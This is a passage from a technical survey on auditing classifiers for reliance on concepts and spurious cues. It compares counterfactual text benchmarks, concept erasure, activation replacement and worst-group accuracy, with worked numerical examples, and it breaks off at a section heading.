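Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger confounding makes explanations more correlational. If so, the concepts ConceptSHAP finds should have less impact as confounding increases, but their average impact was 0.070, 0.038 and 0.069 at the three levels, with no clear trend. The lead of the paper's own method, HI-Concept, did grow, from 0.032 to 0.046 to 0.054. However, HI-Concept's training directly rewards high impact, so a lead on that measure is weak evidence that it found the five shapes that matter. The conclusion is plausible given the algebra and the lens experiment, but this test adds little support.

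ConceptSHAP's concepts reproduced 95.8% of BERT's predictions on film reviews, yet deleting one of them changed that figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. So concepts can together account for nearly all of a classifier's output while each one has almost no effect on it. Redundancy may be part of the reason. The task has only two answers, so when one of the ten concepts is deleted, the other nine can make up for it.

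### Why a human rewrite might be the wrong reference

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object to using human rewrites as the standard. An editor changes a few words, but a customer who had eaten a bad meal might have written an angrier review throughout, so the rewrite only approximates what the customer would have written. They also argue that a method that asks a language model to rewrite the review can score well merely by imitating human editors, because language models edit much as people do. Earlier work had found that this method did best on CEBaB.

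The first objection matters only if we want to measure the total effect of a bad meal. A small edit seems better for measuring the direct effect. The second objection applies to both effects.

### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

Toker and colleagues avoid human editors by inventing the process that produces the texts. They write down a formula for each concept, so that its value depends on the concepts that cause it and on random noise. In their data about nurses, for example, the department is

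round(0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise)

limited to whole numbers from 0 to 3. G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, R is a number that stands for race, and a result of 1 means intensive care while 2 means psychiatric care.

For a male nurse with R = 0 and noise of 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatric care. To find the counterfactual for gender, we keep the noise at 0.8, set G to 0 and recalculate. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the same nurse as a woman works in intensive care. One of the published pairs shows this change. A structural counterfactual like this one keeps the noise fixed and carries the change in G through every formula that depends on G. It therefore measures gender's total effect, including the effect through the department.

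GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then writes both texts. It receives the concept values, an outline taken from real documents or interview questions, and a few facts about the author's life. The outline and facts are the same for both texts. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, which removes random word choice.

There are three datasets, each with seven or eight concepts and between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

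- **Workplace violence.** The text is an interview with a nurse, and the classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- **Disease detection.** The text is a forum post about symptoms, and the classifier chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- **CV screening.** The text is an applicant's personal statement, and the classifier gives one of three grades.

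The formulas don't need to be true of real nurses or applicants, because the reference effect is a fact about the classifier.

### Order-faithfulness

Many importance scores have their own scale, so Toker and colleagues added a measure that compares only the order of effects. For two possible changes to the same text, it tests whether the explanation ranks the two changes correctly by the size of their effect on each class.

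Here is an invented example with a CV classifier. The real effects are the changes in probability after each rewrite.

| | Regular | Good | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect of a better degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Real effect of a certificate | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Difference | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Explanation's score for the degree | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Explanation's score for the certificate | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
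| Difference | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The two differences have the same sign for "regular" and "exceptional" but not for "good", so the order-faithfulness is 2/3. The method's score is the average over texts and pairs of changes, and guessing would score about 0.5. The explanation makes the degree's effect on "exceptional" ten times too small, but this doesn't lower its score. A method with a good score therefore ranks concepts well, but an auditor still wouldn't know how much the classifier relies on any of them. Toker and colleagues therefore also report the error distance, which averages the three distances from CEBaB.

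### Results for eight methods

They tested five models. They fine-tuned three small ones (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the task and used the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives a score for each method's overall ranking of the concepts, averaged over the three datasets.

| Family | Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness, overall ranking |
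|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| | Sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| | Untuned encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Matching by concepts | Predicted probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| | Predicted labels (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Rewriting | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Erasure | LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
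| Concept directions | ConceptSHAP with TCAV directions | – | – | 0.41 |

Matching methods search for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new value of the concept. The best one measured similarity with a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned on the same task. This gave it an advantage on one of the five models being explained, which was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 on that model but 0.70 on GPT-4o, only slightly better than the 0.68 from matching by predicted probabilities.

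The concept directions did no better than chance. Their nine individual scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.62. The average was lowest for the disease data (0.33), where every concept is a symptom that the patient either has or doesn't have, so the poor results weren't limited to concepts such as race, which can't simply be present or absent as stripes can. These rankings come from how ConceptSHAP divides credit, so they don't show how TCAV scores would have done alone.

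The poor result for rewriting is the most surprising, since rewriting is an intervention. Toker and colleagues explain that Gemini's edits reflect its own assumptions rather than the formulas behind the data. That is fair if the aim is to predict total effects in the benchmark's invented world, but an auditor measuring the direct effect wouldn't want Gemini to move the nurse to another department. The benchmark may also favour matching for the same reason that CEBaB favoured rewriting. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts that the matching methods search, so they share a style that Gemini's edits may not.

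The prompt given to Gemini also affected the scores. In a smaller test on the CVs, the prompt the researchers later used had an order-faithfulness of 0.54. Another prompt reached 0.58, although the paper calls the first one the best. The difference is too small to change the ranking of the families.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. "True effect" is the concept's effect on the correct label in the invented data.

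| | DeBERTa | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.350 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 1.192 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.758 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Violence: department | 0.595 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| CV: race | 0.715 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CV: gender | 0.432 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
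| CV: age | 0.613 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| CV: education | 1.297 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |

Toker and colleagues report that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers trained this into them. The only proprietary model they tested, GPT-4o, responded less to gender and age than the fine-tuned models did, but in the violence data it responded more to race than any other model did. Llama, whose weights are public, responded weakly to every concept in that dataset, including the department, so its low scores there don't show that it is specifically insensitive to demographics.

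GPT-4o's apparent response to race may be a response to department. In the violence data, changing the nurse's race often changes the department too, and GPT-4o is very sensitive to department. Testing this would require changing the race while keeping the department the same. Testing whether developers trained away sensitivity to race would require a version of the same model from before that training.

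### Cues that survive a rewrite

Auditors often need to know whether a classifier relies on a suspicious cue at all. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares a correlational way of answering this question with an interventional one. In its main task, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One suspicious cue is a word like "never" in the second sentence, which often occurs with the contradiction label in the training data.

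1. GPT-4o proposes cues as short pieces of code that check whether a text contains them. Statistical tests keep those that are associated with a label. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to ten.
2. The screening step looks at counter-evidence, meaning examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the model still predicts the cue's usual label there more often than it does without the cue, the cue passes.
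3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer.
4. Ravuru and Srivastava count the cue as used if the probability of its usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

| Task | Model | Cues tested by rewriting | Cues confirmed |
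|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |

All ten MNLI cues passed the screening on both models, so the counter-evidence test alone would have flagged four cues for RoBERTa that the rewrites did not confirm. Counter-evidence examples are still ordinary examples, so they also contain whatever else tends to accompany the cue.

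A model may still use a cue that the method doesn't confirm. The cue that failed on both models pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Of the ten cues, it had the strongest association with its label. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by about 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words, a confirmed cue (7.9 points). But it had only 27 usable rewrites, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava think the model probably doesn't use the cue, but the sample seems too small to tell.

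The zeros for film reviews need a different reading. The cues there were lists of words such as "stupid" and "terrible", and the rewritten review had to stay negative, so an editor could replace "terrible" with another negative word. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still use negative language. The zeros therefore show that BERT ignores the concept only if the concept is defined as the words themselves rather than their meaning.

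### What else the language model changes

When a language model writes the counterfactual, it can change more than the intended concept. In the published pair of nurse interviews, the interviewer greets the man by name, as James, but the woman has no name and answers the first question in different words. A classifier might respond to either difference. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because it removes randomness from the writing but not GPT-4o's associations. If GPT-4o writes women's personal statements in a warmer tone, the measured effect of gender will include the effect of that tone. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the data, so the effect is still exact by their definition, but it is contaminated for an auditor who wants to know the effect of gender alone.

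The model that writes the texts can also leave the concept out. Human checkers found 97.9% of the intended concept values in the violence texts and all of them in the disease texts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues think the lower figure for CVs is probably due to GPT-4o filtering socially sensitive content. If a statement never reveals the applicant's race, changing the race may change nothing, and every classifier will look less sensitive to race than it is.

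The most likely error in UNMASK makes a cue look more important than it is. A person who checked 50 accepted MNLI rewrites found that five had weakened the original meaning, for instance by replacing "never" with "rarely". After such a change, the two sentences may no longer contradict each other, and a good classifier should then lower the probability of contradiction. If one rewrite in ten changed the meaning this way and each lowered the probability by 50 points, the average would fall by 5 points even if the classifier didn't rely on the cue. That is above the 3-point threshold and would account for most of the measured effect of negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can't hold every other property of the text fixed. Their rewrites also usually remove several cues at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the single cue.

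The matched controls that help with pictures would also work for text. An auditor could ask the language model to rewrite a text just as much while keeping the cue, then subtract the resulting change in the classifier's output from the change produced by the rewrite that alters the cue. For LIBERTy, GPT-4o could write two texts about the same nurse from differently worded instructions with identical concept values. An effect should be attributed to gender only if it is larger than the difference between the classifier's outputs for those two texts.

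## Does changing a concept inside the network settle the matter?

Editing a photograph or rewriting an interview can change more than the intended concept, so many researchers instead change the network's activations partway through the computation. They either erase the concept from a layer or replace some of the layer's activations with those from a run on an input without the concept. The remaining layers compute an output from the altered activations, and the researchers compare it with the original.

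Changing a concept inside the network tests the model itself, but the result still depends on which activations researchers choose to represent the concept. A poor choice can make a concept that the model ignores look important, or hide one that it uses.

### Erasing a direction

Suppose a layer represents a concept along a direction v of length 1. To erase the concept, we replace the activations h with

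h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula removes that component. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The later layers then receive the same value along v for every input, so they cannot respond to differences in that direction.

Projecting out one direction often leaves traces of the concept in others. INLP, one of the methods in the restaurant-review comparison, therefore trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats the process on what is left. LEACE calculates a single transformation that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible.

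During a debate about probes, erasure became a way to test whether a model uses a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, argued that a probe's accuracy doesn't support conclusions about a model's behaviour. They proposed removing a property from the representation and measuring how much worse the model does its task. For example, they tested whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. Across their analyses, a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the task depended on that property.

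Editing the input could hardly answer the part-of-speech question, because turning a noun into a verb usually means rewriting the sentence around it. When we can edit the input, though, erasing the concept inside the network doesn't always give the same result. On Abraham and colleagues' restaurant reviews, the erasure method INLP predicted the direction of a rewrite's effect better than any other method, but predicted the size of that effect worse than random guessing.

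### Too much or too little

The main objection to erasure is that a direction found from examples can also represent correlated concepts, as CAVs do. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a set-up designed to favour the concept's own features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Erasing the probe's direction therefore also changes those features.

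The two-activation classifier shows how much this can matter. Its melanoma logit is h₁, which records irregular moles, and it ignores h₂, which records rulers. At a correlation of 0.6, the difference of means for "ruler" points along (0.6, 1). Erasing that direction turns the logit into

(h₁ − 0.6h₂) / 1.36

The erasure created a dependence on rulers. Adding a ruler had no effect on the logit in the original network, but now it lowers the logit by 0.88. Ignoring noise, the erasure reduces the logit for an irregular mole with a ruler from 1 to 0.29, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the original classifier relies heavily on rulers.

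This erasure is perfect by the usual standard because no linear probe can find the ruler afterwards, but meeting that standard is also why it gives the wrong answer. In these pictures, h₁ correlates with rulers through irregular moles, so a probe can partly predict the ruler from h₁ alone. An erasure can prevent this only by changing h₁, which is the classifier's output. So when two concepts are correlated and a model uses only one of them, removing every linear trace of the other must change the model's output.

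A direction from a trained probe does better here at first. With little noise (σ² = 0.1), it points along (0.08, 1), and erasing it barely changes the logit. But a new probe can still predict rulers from what remains, so INLP would project again. Because there are only two activations, this second projection removes everything, including the information about the irregular mole.

Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose the concepts are uncorrelated, but the first activation, h₁, is now A + 0.6B + noise, where A is the irregular mole and B is the ruler. The logit is still h₁, so adding a ruler raises it by 1.2. With the same noise, a trained probe detects the ruler almost entirely from h₂. Erasing the probe's direction changes the logit by only about 0.06, and adding a ruler afterward still raises it by 1.09, so an auditor would miss most of the classifier's reliance on the ruler.

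Balancing the examples removes only the first error. Erasing a random direction as a control would show how sensitive the output is to changes of that size, but not whether the "ruler" direction also encodes irregular moles.

### Collateral damage on faces

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much erasing one concept damages others. They erased each of the 40 labelled attributes in turn from CLIP's representations of CelebA portraits. As controls, they used the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. For "male", for example, the most correlated controls were lipstick, heavy makeup, the absence of a beard, attractiveness and stubble.

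They then trained new probes on the altered representations and measured two things.

- **Leakage** is how far a non-linear probe for the erased attribute still beats always guessing the more common answer.
- **Damage** is how much the average accuracy of the probes for the five controls falls.

The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method could erase with at most one percentage point of damage, and the average leakage for those attributes. Obliviator is an earlier non-linear method, and MANCE++ is the best version of Avitan and colleagues' method.

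| Method | Attributes within the limit: least correlated controls | Attributes within the limit: most correlated controls | Leakage in points (least / most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 40 | 40 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| LEACE | 39 | 20 | 6.6 / 3.9 |
| Obliviator | 15 | 2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MANCE++ | 39 | 19 | 0.7 / 0.5 |

With the most correlated controls, LEACE and MANCE++ exceeded the limit for about half of the attributes. INLP never did, but it works in steps, and Avitan and colleagues report the best step within the limit, so INLP could pass by stopping before it had removed much. LEACE's lower leakage in the harder test doesn't mean it erased more, since the average leaves out the 20 attributes that exceeded the limit.

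MANCE++ tries to limit the damage by keeping the altered activations close to natural ones. After two quick linear steps, it repeats the following.

1. Train a non-linear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the picture's nearest neighbours among the unaltered representations, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those natural variations.
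4. Move the representation along the result by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

Following natural variations is meant to avoid unnatural combinations of activations, which could disrupt the later layers much as a black patch in the input does. A version without this restriction stayed within the one-point limit for only 20 attributes with the least correlated controls and 3 with the most correlated. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the restriction, but the unrestricted version also used one step size for every picture, which may explain part of the difference.

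The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Each test used 300 pictures, so one percentage point of damage is 15 wrong answers out of 1,500. Leakage is also hard to detect for rare attributes such as baldness, because answering "not bald" every time is nearly always right.

Their tests on text show more clearly how much linear erasure can miss. They erased gender from the representations of short biographies in 13 language models. After LEACE, a non-linear probe still identified the gender 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. After MANCE++, which was allowed to damage the models' information about profession by up to five points, the probe did no better than guessing.

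These experiments measure what probes can read from a representation, not what a classifier does with it. Some of the lost accuracy may be correct, since a probe for lipstick that partly relied on signs of gender should become less accurate when those signs disappear. But the result is a reason for caution in audits, because if we erase "male" and a classifier's "attractive" output changes, the cause could be the lost information about makeup or beards.

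### Replacing the activations at the cue's location

Activation replacement doesn't need a concept direction. The auditor runs the network on a picture with the concept and on a matched copy without it, then transfers some activations from the second run to the first. If h⁺ and h⁻ are a layer's activations in the two runs, the altered activations are

(1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻

M is 1 at the locations to replace and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To test the effect of a ruler in a photograph, one would set M to 1 at the locations in the layer that correspond to the ruler.

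Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this at successive layers to find out how long a visual cue's effect stays tied to the cue's location. They mainly used two datasets of composite images.

- **Waterbirds** places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background, which is the cue.
- **UrbanCars** shows urban and country cars with two cues, the background and an extra object. Each matches the car 95% of the time in training.

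Because the pictures come in layers, the researchers could change a cue without altering the bird or the car. They replaced backgrounds with ones of the opposite type and removed the extra objects. They kept only the pairs of original and changed pictures in which the change lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, about half of the suitable pairs. The classifier therefore relies on the cue in every pair they kept, so the experiment can reveal false negatives but not false positives.

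Their main measure is the withdrawability score. At layer l it is

W = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀)

where z is the logit for the original picture, z₀ is the logit for the picture without the cue, and z_l is the logit after the replacement at layer l. If removing the cue from the picture lowers the logit from 5 to 3, and a replacement lowers it to 3.2, then W is 0.9. If a later replacement lowers it only to 4.8, W is 0.1.

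The replacement reproduced most of the effect of changing the picture in early layers, but usually not in later ones. Wang and Lu define "lock-in" as W of at most 0.2 in three successive tested layers.

| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth at which it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% of the way through |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 57% |
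| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 62% |

An auditor who tested only a late layer could therefore see almost no effect and conclude that the classifier ignores the background, even though changing the background in the picture clearly changes the output.

### Where the cue's effect goes

The effect survives because the cue's influence has spread to other locations. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring locations, and a transformer can pass information between any two patches. Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location. In 80–89% of the pairs that showed both changes, this share halved before lock-in began.

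For the vision transformer, part of the result follows from the design of the test. Such networks usually compute their answer from the class token, an extra set of activations with no location in the picture. Wang and Lu never replace it. By the last layer, the class token already holds everything the output depends on, so replacing the other activations there doesn't change the output, whatever the classifier relies on.

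The ResNet result is more surprising. After its last block, a ResNet-50 averages the activations over all locations and applies a linear layer, so at that point W is exactly the share of the cue's effect that passes through the replaced locations. If W stays below 0.2 through the last block, more than four-fifths of the background's effect must pass through the locations over the bird, even though the background often covers most of the picture. This is possible, because late activations over the bird also respond to its surroundings, but it is worth checking directly.

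In Wang and Lu's controls, replacing activations at random locations didn't produce the same pattern, and neither did exchanging one background for another of the same type. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. They also tried a second way of choosing the new background for 2,312 pairs, and the lock-in depths from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.79.

They also trained a small network to predict what the activations would have been without the cue, and applied it at every layer. This correction worked best at a layer before lock-in for 83–91% of the pairs. Chance would give about 60%, because about that share of the layers comes before lock-in. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the accuracy of this correction on the worst-performing subgroup of Waterbirds as 93.8% in one place and 85.4% in another.

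Other evidence suggests that examining a single layer is a poor way to find a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some parts of a network on data with a shortcut and other parts on data without it, and found that no single part accounted for the shortcut.

### Does erasing the cue remove its influence?

Wang and Lu also compared replacement with erasure on the same pictures. To avoid erasing the bird or car along with the cue, they fitted the erasures on examples balanced for both. They report how accurately a linear probe near the output could still identify the cue. They also report a residual, which compares the classifier's prediction after the intervention with its prediction for the picture without the cue. The residual is 1 if the intervention changes nothing and 0 if the two predictions match.

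| Intervention | Probe accuracy (chance is 50%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| Zeros at the cue's location | 75.8% | 0.47 |
| LEACE at the cue's location | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| LEACE at every location | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Replacement at one fixed layer | 55.2% | 0.19 |
| Replacement at a layer chosen for each picture | 51.9% | 0.07 |

Wang and Lu conclude that a cue can still influence the prediction after a linear probe can no longer find it. This is plausible, since LEACE removes only linear information. But the residuals of 0.27 and 0.28 are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem.

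For backgrounds, the comparison picture has the opposite cue instead of no cue. Suppose a water background raises the logit by 1 and a land background lowers it by 1. Changing water to land moves the logit by 2, while a perfect erasure, which leaves neither, moves it by only 1. The residual is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows with the square of small differences, so a perfect erasure would leave a residual of about 0.25.

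This can't explain the whole result, because the average also includes the UrbanCars objects, which the researchers simply removed. But the measure is clearly biased towards replacement, because replacement copies its activations from the same run that serves as the standard. The residual would also rise if an erasure damaged the network's information about the bird or the car.

The table still supports the narrower claim that, even after an intervention, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the cue affects the output. Replacement at one fixed layer left the cue slightly easier for a probe to find than LEACE did, but it brought the prediction closer to the prediction for the changed picture.

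### When the tests disagree

If editing the input changes the output but replacing activations inside the network doesn't, the effect may pass through activations that the auditor didn't replace. Replacing more of them makes a false negative less likely but also makes the test less informative. If we replace a whole layer, the output is exactly what the edited input produces, so W is 1 whichever layer we choose and we learn nothing new.

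The opposite disagreement can occur even without contaminated directions. In the earlier example of overlapping concepts, adding a ruler lowers the logit by 1.2 through the first activation and raises it by 1.2 through the second, so the output doesn't change. Replacing only the second activation with its value from a picture without a ruler lowers the logit by 1.2. This shows that the second activation affects the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier relies on rulers.

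Editing the input is the better test of whether a classifier relies on a concept, because it combines the effects of all the routes through the network. It can't show which layers or locations the effect passes through. Replacing activations inside the network with those from a matched picture can show this, but the matched picture is itself made by editing the input. If the edit leaves a visible seam, both tests may measure the response to the seam.

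Erasure doesn't require a matched picture, so it is useful for concepts that nobody can edit cleanly, such as a word's part of speech or the mood of a party. But the auditor then has no edited input to check the result against. For a ruler, editing the photograph first makes more sense. Replacing activations is worthwhile only if the output changes and we want to know how the ruler affects it through the network.

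## How should partial reliance be detected and measured?

When a classifier weighs a concept together with other evidence, the concept's effect differs from picture to picture. Even after cleanly editing several hundred photographs and recording how the output changes, an auditor therefore can't describe the classifier well with a yes-or-no verdict on whether it uses rulers, or with an average effect.

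### Effects that cancel and cues that replace each other

If adding a ruler raises the melanoma probability by 0.3 in half the pictures, say those of small moles, and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the mean effect is 0. A score that divides this mean by the spread, like the one Tokas and colleagues use, would also be 0. The mean absolute effect, which ignores the signs, is 0.3.

Effects that cancel on average still cause errors. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on models that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, splits a model's mean squared error into two parts:

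E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

Here h is the model's output, y is the right answer, and h̄ is the average output over the spurious feature's possible values, with the legitimate features fixed. The formula holds if the spurious feature adds no information about y in the data people use the model on. Because the last term squares each deviation, opposite effects add up rather than cancel. If half the moles of each size have a ruler, the output is 0.15 above or below its average depending on whether a ruler is present, which adds 0.0225 to the error.

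Redundant cues cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier predicts "melanoma" whenever a picture contains either a ruler or an ink marking on the skin. In a picture with both, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, but removing both does. An auditor who removes one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither.

The ruler matters only when there is no ink, so testing it equally often with and without ink gives a mean effect of 0.5. In a real collection, the mean effect depends on how often the cues occur together. If 90% of the pictures have ink, it is 0.1.

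The table compares four rules a classifier might follow. The averages give equal weight to pictures with and without ink. The interaction is f(both cues) − f(ruler only) − f(ink only) + f(neither), where f is the output, between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Fall in output when the ruler goes (both cues present) | Fall when both go | Mean effect of ruler | Mean absolute effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
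| Either cue is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both cues are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each cue adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly one cue must be present | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The top three rules have the same mean effect and the same mean absolute effect, but their interactions differ.

Tokas and colleagues seem to have found a real case of redundancy in PRUE, a model that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one taken at planting and one at harvest. Hiding "complex cultivation patterns" in either image hardly changed the output, but hiding them in both changed it a lot. They infer that PRUE has learned that these patterns look different in the two seasons, but the result shows only that having them visible in either image is enough for PRUE.

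### Six measures of partial reliance

No single number covers all these cases, so an auditor has to choose measures that fit the claim.

| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed effect | Average the changes in output | Opposite effects cancel |
| Absolute effect | Average the sizes of the changes, ignoring signs | Random disturbance from the edit never cancels |
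| Flip rate | Count the pictures whose predicted class changes | Misses changes that don't cross the decision threshold |
| Share of total influence | Divide the concept's influence by the sum for all tested concepts | Stays the same if every influence halves |
| Interaction | Compare changing two concepts together with changing each alone | Needs four versions of every picture |
| Sufficiency under conflict | Set the concept against the other evidence and count how often the prediction follows it | A weaker cue can lose every time |

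The flip rate depends heavily on how confident the classifier is. Suppose a ruler adds 0.05 to every melanoma probability. If all the outputs lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, no prediction flips. If a fifth lie just under 0.5, a fifth of the predictions flip, even though the ruler raises the probabilities by the same amount. Wang and Lu therefore count a cue as evidence when removing it lowers the logit, even if the predicted class stays the same.

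*Belief-Sim* (2026), which simulates how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation, reports both the flip rate and the mean absolute change in probability. On one test set, removing a shortcut flipped 11% of the labels from a fully fine-tuned language model and none from a version in which the researchers trained only the head. The change in probability is more useful in the second case, because removing the shortcut could have a modest effect on every example without flipping any labels.

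Absolute effects need a control because random disturbances from an edit don't cancel out when their sizes are averaged. If these disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean absolute effect will be about 0.04 even for a concept the classifier ignores, while the mean signed effect will be nearly zero.

Conflict tests are popular because they give a clear winner. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses them to define a shortcut: one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model shows a stronger mistaken reliance on it when the two disagree. However, the losing cue can still matter. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 times the evidence from a mole to 0.4 times the evidence from a ruler, where each is +1 or −1, and answers by the sign of the total. Its answer follows the mole in every conflict, although the ruler has 40% of the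 weight.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make a similar objection to a well-known conflict experiment that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Image networks mostly classified these images by texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture also covered the background, which gave it an advantage, and that a network may follow a cue because that cue is more conspicuous.

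They suppressed one kind of information at a time instead. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced texture. It kept only 28% after they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the squares, which disrupts local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, the shuffling removed more information than the filter did. By their own measurements at nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. This probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

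### Worst-group accuracy

Most research on spurious correlations measures reliance by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on, rather than by changing the cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it a training target in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divide the data into groups by label and spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, a dataset they built, each combination of bird type and background is a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

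An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% of those in the worst group. That gap is harmful, and worst-group accuracy is the right measure for someone who has to use the classifier on that group. Researchers also use it to infer reliance. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) measures a classifier's spurious bias by the difference between its average and worst-group accuracy, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) states that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes.

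A classifier that ignores the spurious attribute has high worst-group accuracy only if every group is easy to classify without that attribute. If it ignores backgrounds but recognises only 60% of water birds, whatever the background, its worst-group accuracy is 60% or lower. A classifier that relies on backgrounds can have a worst-group accuracy of 100%. For example, it might give the correct bird a probability of 0.95 on a matching background and 0.55 on the wrong one. Every answer is then right, although changing the background changes the probability by 0.4.

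Sagawa and colleagues' results show how memorisation can affect worst-group accuracy. The network that scored 60.0% on the worst test group scored 100% on the training pictures in every group. Anyone who measured worst-group accuracy only on the training pictures would have missed the problem.

Attempts to fix a classifier can also change its accuracy and reliance in unexpected ways. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) reports that removing a spurious feature may make a model less accurate, with larger losses for some groups than others. Retraining only a network's last layer often raises worst-group accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes this gain mainly to better group balance in the retraining data, but leaves open how retraining changes the weights on legitimate and spurious features.

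Which methods appear to work also depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++. The paper estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation. The correlation was not a main factor for NICO++, so low worst-group accuracy there mostly reflects some other difficulty.

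Average accuracy is even less informative about which features a classifier uses. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), two classifiers that accurately detected whether a person wears glasses relied on quite different features, including different spurious ones.

### Swapping the parts of a ship

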